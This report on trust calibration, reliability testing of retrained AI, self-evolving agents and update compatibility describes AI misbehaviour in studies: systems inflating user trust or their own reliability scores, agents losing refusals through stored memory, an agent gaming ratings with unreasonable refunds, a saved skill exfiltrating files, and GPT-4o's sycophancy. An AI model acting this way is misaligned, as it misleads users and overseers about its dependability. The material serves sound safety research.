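Several experiments suggest that this would be easy. In Ding and colleagues' test, explanations that added context without correcting anything raised estimated trust in 7 of 10 cases. They also raised it in 3 of the 4 cases where people already trusted the chatbot too much. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained itself. In *Trust-Aware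 Planning* (2021), a robot that considered the person's trust when choosing its actions ended with an average trust score of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for one that chose at random. The researchers had predicted higher trust and counted this as a success, but in that comparison they didn't ask whether the robot deserved it.

Defenders of adaptive calibration can reply that every machine influences trust, whether or not anyone designs it to. Where it places a mark or how it words an answer has some effect, so it may be safer to choose that effect deliberately. This is a fair reason not to treat the present program as neutral, but it doesn't follow that the program itself should choose the effect.

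A more substantial reply is to change the goal. Developers could penalise trust that is too high for the machine's reliability as well as trust that is too low, so that the machine would gain nothing by inflating trust. But a machine that also influences its own reliability score can narrow the gap between the two by raising that score instead of lowering the person's trust. In Ding and colleagues' test, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but in three of them the person's trust rose, and the gap narrowed only because the observer had raised the chatbot's score. The higher scores may have been fair if the corrected answers were better, but they recorded the observer's judgement of each intervention, not a measurement of the answers.

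Developers could also limit the machine to giving people evidence, such as its record on similar scans, and rule out apologies and flattery. This would help, though the machine could still mislead people by selecting which accurate results to show. Even honest caution can increase trust. Participants' estimated trust rose both times the chatbot explained its limits. Two cases are weak evidence, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a statement of uncertainty will make its radiologist more careful.

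The most useful safeguard is to test what an intervention does to the radiologist's decisions. Suppose she accepts 80 per cent of the program's right marks and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Once explanations are added to the program, she accepts 90 and 60 per cent. Her trust ratings have probably risen too, but d′ has fallen from about 1.1 to 1.0. She accepts more marks but is no better at telling which are right. Helpful explanations would widen the gap between the two rates.

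This test catches inflation whatever the program's purpose, as long as the program doesn't choose the test cases or supply the answers. The hospital could let the program estimate the radiologist's trust and suggest a response, while someone else measures how reliable the program is and decides which responses to allow.

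## Measuring the dependability of a machine that changes

Checking whether the radiologist trusts the program too much requires a separate measure of how often the program fails. A test on a few hundred tumours will reveal a common failure, such as missing seven tumours in a hundred, but it may contain no examples of a rare failure even when the danger is real. Suppose the hospital worries most about the program missing a tumour more than three centimetres across, and will accept this on at most one scan in 10,000.

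### What a clean record can show

Let p be the probability that the program fails in this way on any one scan. If the scans are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

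p ≈ 3/n.

If the system processes n scans without a failure, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean scans therefore put the rate below about 3 in 1,000, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean scans. For 99 per cent confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so the hospital would need about 46,000. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n.

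The bound means that a program with a higher failure rate would rarely produce such a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

Statistical testing is practical for moderate targets. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 failure-free demands to show. Much stricter targets are out of reach, since showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion failure-free uses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard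 it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

The derivation assumes that p is the same on every scan, that results are independent of one another, and that the test scans resemble those the program will process in use. It also assumes that someone would notice a failure, which in the hospital may take a year.

It is easy to overlook whether tests are independent. If many of the test scans come from the same few patients, a thousand scans provide much less evidence than a thousand separate cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if a cautious assessor has little other evidence and suspects that results come in runs, more tests without failures should, beyond some point, make the assessor *less* confident. A likely reason is that an unreliable program whose failures cluster can also produce a very long run without failures, and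 each further success makes clustering more plausible.

### A new version every week

Now suppose the hospital retrains the program every week, and the program reads 1,000 scans a week. If evidence about one version doesn't count towards the next, each version can collect at most 1,000 scans without a failure. The hospital can then never show that any version fails on fewer than about 3 scans in 1,000, which is 30 times its limit. To show that a version meets the limit, the hospital would have to keep it unchanged for 30 weeks.

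Even 3 in 1,000 may make the program look more dependable than it is. If ten of the week's scans contain a large tumour and the program marks all ten, it has passed only ten relevant tests and could still be missing up to 26 per cent of large tumours.

The hospital could test each version faster by running it on stored scans before using it on patients. An archive of 30,000 scans with confirmed results would be enough to finish the test overnight, as long as the program had never trained on them and they still resembled scans from current patients. But the archive becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because staff who keep the versions that pass and rework the ones that fail gradually select programs that suit those particular scans.

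By the same formula, thirty weeks of clean scans from 30 different versions put the *average* failure rate of those versions below about 1 in 10,000. This bound holds even if the versions differ, because for a given average, a clean record is most likely when all the versions are equally good. But the same average would result if 29 versions had a failure rate of zero and one had a rate of 3 in 1,000. The record also gives no bound for the 31st version unless the hospital has reason to expect it to be like the others.

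### When old evidence can count

Engineers and regulators often assume that a new system will be at least as good as the one it replaces. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. The paper examines how strong a claim of reliability this belief can support.

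Its method is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how unreliable the system might be, and revises it as test results come in. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version they state only a few beliefs they can defend. They then search all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate of the system's reliability.

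To carry evidence over from an old version to a new one, the assessor has to supply three numbers:

- p_A, a failure probability that the old version probably doesn't exceed
- α, the assessor's remaining doubt about that, so that the old version meets the bound with probability 1 − α
- c, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Together these guarantee a probability of at least c − α that the old version meets the bound *and* the new one is no worse. The method assigns the rest of the probability wherever it makes the new version look worst. Before any tests, that means a version that always fails, and the expected failure probability could be as high as

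1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A).

With p_A = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this comes to 11 per cent. The figure is useless by itself, but tests without failures lower it quickly, because a version that always fails would fail the first test. The middle column below gives the paper's results for these beliefs. The last column applies the same formula to an assessor who thinks the new version is as likely to be worse as not.

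| Clean uses of the new version | Worst-case expected failures per 1,000 uses, c = 0.9 | The same, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 510 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The assessor's confidence in the update matters a great deal after ten tests and very little after a thousand. This is reassuring for the hospital, which would struggle to say whether c should be 0.9 or 0.7. (These figures are averages over the assessor's remaining doubt, so the hospital shouldn't compare them directly with the 95 per cent bound of 3 in 1,000.)

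However, the result never drops below p_A. The assessor has said only that the old version is probably no worse than 1 in 1,000 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old, and both statements would hold if both versions failed exactly once in 1,000 uses. More testing can't rule this out completely. The method therefore works for the hospital, whose limit is 1 in 10,000, only if the hospital already has strong evidence that some earlier version met that limit.

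Littlewood and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the assessor can give some probability that the old system has no faults. With a 50 per cent chance of no faults and the other beliefs unchanged, 10,000 clean uses bring the worst case down to about 4 in 100,000. That belief could be fair for a small shutdown program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a neural network that already misses seven tumours in a hundred.

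Evidence from the old system doesn't always reduce the testing needed, either. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor has a detailed prior for the old system, with an average of one failure in 1,000 uses, and is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Supporting a claim of about 1.1 failures in 10,000 uses then takes 100,000 failure-free uses, compared with about 40,000 under the ordinary formula at 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 uses support a much stronger claim of 2.6 failures in 100,000, which would take 175,000 uses under the ordinary formula. Carrying evidence over therefore helps most when the assessor is nearly certain that the update has made the system no worse, and retraining seldom justifies that much confidence.

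A hospital manager would probably ask whether the program will get through next week without a failure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to this question and derive the lowest probability that a given number of future uses will all be free of failures. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a version fails on at most 1 scan in 10,000 and assumes nothing more. After 1,000 scans without a failure, the formula gives at least an 88 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures, provided that the hospital does not change the version. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so the hospital would have to redo the calculation for each claim.

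### When the beliefs are wrong

The method protects an assessor who is unsure, but not one who is confident but wrong. Suppose the old version fails on 1 scan in 1,000 and the new one fails on 2, but the hospital is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The new version has about a one in seven chance of completing its first 1,000 scans without a failure. If it does, the assessor would report an expected failure rate of at most 1.04 in 1,000, about half the true rate. More testing would probably expose the mistake, but weekly retraining leaves no time for it.

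Retraining also makes such mistakes more likely than ordinary software repair does. Someone who fixes a bug means to change one thing and usually improves it. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so the program can find more tumours overall but still get worse at finding one kind, such as those near the collarbone. The hospital therefore has to justify c for the particular failure it fears rather than rely on a better average.

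Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's complete prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In the example above, with that certainty, reusing the prior gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million after 100,000 failure-free uses, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million. Reusing the prior lets failure-free tests of the new system strengthen the belief that it is excellent. The assessor has no grounds for that, having said only that it is no worse than the old one.

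The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The hospital might move a well-tested version to a new scanner and assume that the new images are no harder to read. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Ariane 5's first flight failed in 1996. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, by Salako, Strigini and Zhao, also treats "proven in use" and "stress-tested" as claims of this kind, because they all apply evidence from one system or setting to another.

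### Many small updates

Small doubts about each update add up over a long series. Suppose the hospital is 99 per cent sure that each weekly version is no worse than the last. If the risks are independent, it can be only about 60 per cent sure that none of 50 updates made things worse. If they aren't, its confidence could be as low as 50 per cent.

The usual approval test has a similar weakness. It checks whether a new version is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the old one by more than a small margin. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what happens when a manufacturer applies such tests repeatedly. In its scheme, an acceptable update may be slightly worse on some measures as long as it is better on at least one. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates could each reduce false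 alarms a little and lower the detection rate by one point. The rate would fall from 93 per cent to 83, although every update followed the rule. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials.

Comparing every update with the original version limits the total decline but allows the hospital to replace a much-improved program with one that barely matches the original. A test that wrongly passes one bad update in twenty will also let some through if the manufacturer proposes enough. Feng and colleagues designed two policies that limit the rate of bad approvals over the whole series of updates. In simulations, these controlled bio-creep and still approved most good updates, while the simpler policies regularly allowed it.

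The guarantee holds only if the population and data source stay constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of error control requires the data to follow the same distribution over the entire period. Co-learning breaks that condition in at least one way, since the radiologist's corrections change as she does. The hospital could reduce the problem by judging updates only against biopsies and other confirmed results, though her decisions also affect which patients have a biopsy.

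### Agents that change without retraining

So far the hospital has known when its program changed. But a language-model agent, which carries out tasks such as answering messages or running code, can change while its weights stay the same. It may store notes, as a chatbot does about its user, and also small programs for later use or whole procedures, called "skills". If its memory changes after every task, each "version" is used only about once, which is too few uses for the 3/n rule to be useful.

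*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it *misevolution* when this kind of self-improvement leads to harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and saved the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this process, but only 54.4 per cent when it could consult the saved strategies. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so measuring refusals alone would have overstated the damage. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references reduced that share to 13.1 per cent, which was still far above where it started.

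The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A hospital that had seen 50 rounds without a problem would have had no warning.

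The paper also reports problems with tools and workflows. When eight language models each created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, their work on the second task was unsafe in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This rate doesn't by itself show a decline. The evidence on workflows is stronger because it compares the same system before and after tuning. Automatic tuning for better coding results cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the tuned workflow looked harmless.

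### Is memory really the cause?

A change in an agent's safety could have other causes, such as longer prompts or harder requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the first possibility. They let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. On one set of web-browsing tasks, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 37 to 50 per cent for agents using GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A rise of six points is weak evidence on its own, but all seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests.

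The researchers then replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51 per cent with the experience and 38 per cent with the extra instructions, so length explained almost none of the rise. They attribute the rise to the content of experience from harmless tasks, which shows ways to get things done but includes hardly any examples of when to stop. Storing refusals too made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep learning, safety fell early and no model returned to its starting level.

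Harder requests are a more serious problem for anyone who only counts failures over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an e-mail agent on 1,867 real messages from the energy company Enron in the months before it collapsed. Violations, such as revealing private information, increased as the agent's memory grew. But they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

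To separate the two effects, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 messages. They tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything from the test. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same model without memory had answered safely. In simulated offices, including a medical practice, the rate of these violations rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for agents that searched widely through old material. It stayed flat at about 10 to 20 per cent for an agent that mostly used recent messages. The upward trend generally persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of past messages, so what the agents had stored seems to matter more than the sequence.

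These rates are much higher than a user would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but rose in the same way. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that help software developers, and violations increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each test had 20 requests, so the difference between GPT-5.4's final rates on two platforms, 10 and 30 per cent, is only four requests.

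Ordinary statistics apply again if the assessor saves a copy of the system, because the copy does not change during testing. But 40 requests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent for that copy and that kind of request. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 30,000 runs without a failure for every copy tested. This may be feasible for software that runs in a simulated office, if someone can write enough realistic requests and check the answers.

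### Skills learned from bad tasks

Stored skills can carry harm from one task to later ones, even when the original request is no longer present. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to send local configuration files to an outside address and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out that person's files too.

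The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through sequences that mixed malicious and harmless tasks. Then they cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agents three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them for the new tasks, and 15 caused harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new tasks fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent.

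That seems to conflict with the finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, but Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would do harm during an innocent task, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether it would go along with a harmful request. Harmless experience seems to do little damage in the first case and more in the second, so a hospital would need to test both. It should also be wary of judging an agent by its usefulness, because learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

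For one agent, checking skills when it saved them and again when it retrieved them cut harm in the new tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer of those tasks, 41 per cent instead of 53. With gentler checks, it completed 52 per cent and harm occurred in 5.3 per cent. All four agents in the study used the same language model, so the figures could be quite different with another.

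The experiments show that safety often declines as agents accumulate experience, and that how much it declines depends heavily on their design. Safety stayed flat with short-term memory, and 6 of the 21 skill-learning combinations caused no harm in the new tasks. The rates will soon be out of date as models improve, but testing saved copies against an agent without memory should remain useful for longer.

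### Which attributes have usable measures

Availability is the easiest of the five attributes of dependability to measure in a changing system. The hospital can see at once when the program is down and add up the downtime across versions, including time lost to updates.

The reliability of a fixed version or a saved copy can be measured, within the limits of 3/n. For agents, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) adds measures of the learning itself. Its method is to copy the agent's stored memories or skills at intervals and test each copy on unseen tasks, to find out whether the agent has improved on new work, lost ability on old work, or failed to drop a rule that no longer applies. There is still no measure of the *next* version's reliability that doesn't depend on someone's belief about the update.

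Measures of safety are weaker. Tests with harmful or difficult requests can show that an agent has become less safe, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how often patients will come to harm, because the requests don't represent ordinary use and the worst outcomes are too rare to appear in a few hundred trials. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found no standard framework for measuring how an agent's memory goes wrong, so they built a set of tests to supply one.

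Integrity, the absence of improper alterations, is harder still to measure. For a frozen program, the hospital can compare the installed file with the approved one and treat any difference as a breach. A learning system is supposed to change, so a difference doesn't prove a breach. Someone has to trace each change to its source and decide whether it was proper. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists methods for tracing where memories came from as one of the field's main gaps.

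Maintainability has the least evidence behind it. The hospital can time how long it takes to restore last month's program, but it also needs to know whether the fault is permanently fixed. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little work on repairing whatever an agent has built from a bad memory, or on retesting the agent once it resumes learning. They point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, but proving a repair means checking everywhere the bad material might be used again. The scan reader has a simpler version of this problem. If the hospital restores the old version but leaves the careless deletions in its archive, the next retraining can bring the fault back.

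## What an update does to a user who had learned the old version

An update that reduces a system's errors can still cause problems, because a radiologist who learned the old version knows where that version tends to fail, but not where the new one does. If the new version makes fewer mistakes but makes them where she has stopped checking, more mistakes may reach patients than before.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The program is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may follow wrong advice about them because she still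 trusts the program as she did before the update.

### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users. An update is compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusts the program and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts, so there is also a stricter standard that ignores the user. It requires the new version to be right on every case the old one got right. Few updates manage this, and the compatibility score measures how close they come:

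compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 1,000 old scans. The old version reads 900 correctly and the new one 940, but 45 of the new version's 60 errors are on scans the old one had right. The new version is therefore right on 855 of the 900 scans the old one read correctly, a score of 0.95.

This score is close to the lowest possible with 60 errors, even though it sounds high. It would have been 0.93 if all 60 errors had been new, and 0.94 if they had fallen on the scans at random, in which case about 54 would have been new. This update is therefore barely more compatible than one whose errors were unrelated to the old version's. For an accurate program, the number of new errors is more informative than the score.

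Suppose the old version made 100 errors, all in places the radiologist had learned to check. She caught 80, so 20 got through. With the new version, 15 errors remain in those places and she catches 12. The other 45 are in places where she no longer looks carefully, and she catches 5. Now 43 errors get through, more than twice as many as before, even though the program makes 40 per cent fewer. To do as well as before, she would have to catch 28 of the 45 new ones.

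### An experiment with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers inspected boxes for defects, with help from an AI called Marvin. For each box, a player could accept Marvin's answer or have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. The defects were random, so nobody could become good at spotting them. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

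Halfway through the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. One group got a compatible update, which made mistakes on only some of the boxes the old version got wrong, such as small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which made mistakes on boxes the old version got right. Teams with the compatible update did better than teams with no update, but teams with the incompatible one did worse because the players had to relearn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

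The payments help explain the result. A player who knew the weak spot perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. One unexpected error cost 16 cents, as much as the better version would add over 80 boxes. With a smaller penalty, the incompatible update might have done no harm. Players saw the result after every box and soon recovered, but a radiologist who waits a year to learn of a missed tumour will take much longer to correct her mental model.

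### Training a version to keep old successes

Ordinary training takes no account of what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new versions were all better at the task, but their compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model predicting hospital deaths.

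The remedy is to add a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ·D.

L is the usual penalty for errors. D, called *dissonance*, is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. With λ = 1, a mistake on a scan the old version read correctly is penalized twice as heavily as the same mistake on a scan the old version misread.

Raising λ made the new versions more compatible. Accuracy fell only a little at first, but noticeably beyond a certain point. A developer can therefore usually gain some compatibility with little loss, and has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's predictions. This worked less well, and in its simplest form it also trains the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes.

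### Regressions in later models

Researchers now often call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. They calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on computer vision, divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, which gives 4.5 per cent in the hospital's example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 5 per cent, or one minus the compatibility score.

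*MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates to language models caused more flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, when the new version was only slightly better. On some tasks the flip rate exceeded 60 per cent. Adding a small component trained for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the gains.

Sheng and Lu examined five updates within families of language models such as Qwen and Llama. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old versions had solved. The models were small, had their reasoning modes switched off, and dated from April 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

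A warning about which answers had probably got worse would help users. Sheng and Lu tried several signals for this. The new version's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No signal was best across all updates. In code, the old version's low confidence was a poor guide to which answers got worse, so these were not simply the hardest cases.

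The researchers also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version, which repaired some flips but lost some of the new version's improvements. Only one of the three cases they highlight produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, and they chose the signals after seeing the results.

A Norwegian study found regressions in software much like the hospital's. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammogram reader on 117,709 past screening examinations. The table counts the cancers that each version gave its highest risk score. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed between screenings, after a screening that found no cancer.

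| | Old version | New version | Both versions | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 631 | 0.98 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 66 | 0.73 |

The new version gave its highest score to 23 interval cancers that the old one had rated lower, and lowered its score for 24 others, so the total with the highest score barely changed. Both radiologists had judged 20 of those 24 examinations normal, so the program's warning would have mattered most for these patients. However, nobody in the study used the scores to read the scans, and some of the cancers may not have been visible yet, so the figures do not show how many cancers a radiologist would have missed without the warnings.

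An update can also change what a familiar number means. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* found that a new version of a program for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays was more accurate but generally gave higher scores. A clinic that kept its old threshold would send many more healthy people for further tests. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found a similar problem with another program and recommended evaluating new versions as new products. Changing the threshold in the software would not change the judgment of a reader who has learned that 60 is a worrying score.

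### When the machine's character changes

A compatibility score requires a right answer for each case, but there is no right answer for much of what people learn about a chatbot, such as how cautious it is or how readily it disagrees with them.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented changes in the behaviour of deployed language models in 2023. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites their work among the evidence that commercial AI services can change substantially, often without notice to users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gives a recent example from Mistral's chatbot, whose interface changed in September 2026 while it was being tested for the study. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell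 from 4.05 to 2.92. Its answers also varied less from one run to the next, so by that measure it had improved. The main sign visible to users was a renamed option. Mistral does not state which model runs the new interface, so the cause of the changes is unclear.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

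The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not report testing the effect of each change separately.

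Before the release, the model did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence, since people tend to like flattery and the company had already used similar ratings to train the update.

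By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

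### Users who wanted the old version back

Many users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how the company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after protests. OpenAI retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o.

When a model was removed, some users lost a companion and others lost a working tool that they had spent months learning to use. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts expressed attachment to the model, and one user called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. The posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so they can't show how many users were affected. But they show that a better model may be no substitute for one that people have learned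 to work with.

Users described the newer models as "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had tested whether this was true. A user who misses the old version may notice every difference and count it as a fault.

A new model may prompt people to start learning again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that the change may have led them to start exploring again. But these users had chosen to try a model they knew was new, while a radiologist whose program changes overnight under the same name has no such prompt.

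### Do the remedies help?

Release notes could provide that prompt if they described the right changes. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their language models. Eight published release notes, but these mostly covered new models and prices, and only two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. The study measured what companies disclose, so it can't show whether better notes would change what users do. A note that the program now performs worse near the collarbone would be useful to the radiologist, but one that said only "improved accuracy" would be worse than no note if it led her to check less.

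Staged release exposes fewer people to a bad update, but it catches only the problems that someone is measuring. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first and went ahead after encouraging results. A hospital that gave the new version to two radiologists and counted how many of its marks they kept could make the same mistake. It would need to test whether the radiologists had begun to miss tumours they used to find.

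Pinning a model gives users more control. A developer requests a dated version and, in principle, keeps getting it until the company retires it. All nine companies offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin. Many customers use a general name instead. One of DeepSeek's, "deepseek-chat", referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

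Even a pinned model may behave differently if the company changes its standing instructions or safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety report. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, comes closer by identifying each version with a code computed from its contents. Pinning could not have given everyone who wanted the GPT-4o they knew that version. The last dated version was from November 2024, and Wu reports that OpenAI never issued dated copies of the later versions people had used in ChatGPT.

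Retraining the user addresses the outdated mental model directly. Bansal and colleagues doubted it would be practical, because updates may be too frequent and their effects too numerous or obscure to summarise. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) provide some of the most relevant experimental evidence that retraining can help. They had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the software used the corrections to choose a new version of the agent. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a notice, and the software installed the new version automatically.

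When the new version was worse overall, people who had seen the board where the two versions differed most chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who had seen the familiar board. The researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. Seeing the familiar board helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board but misled them about the others. People were about equally satisfied with each kind of demonstration, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the better one.

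The hospital could similarly show the radiologist the scans on which the two versions differ most. It would need scans with confirmed results, because the researchers had to know how well both versions had scored to choose their boards. The experiment also used a grid with six ready-made agents, which is far simpler than a lung. It tested whether people could judge an update, but not whether they caught the new version's mistakes afterwards.

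### The case against compatibility

A compatible update preserves the user's habits, even bad ones. If a radiologist has stopped searching the middle of the lung because the old version was good there, a compatible update lets her keep skipping it. She will be no better prepared to work when the program is down or to catch the errors it still makes.

If the hospital's answers on file include the radiologist's careless deletions, the score would count an old version that missed those tumours as right and a new version that found them as making new errors. Training for compatibility would then penalise the improvement. Similarly, someone used to a flattering chatbot might experience honest disagreement as a regression. Wu reports that OpenAI counted less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some of the users who wanted the old model back may have wanted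 what the company had meant to remove.

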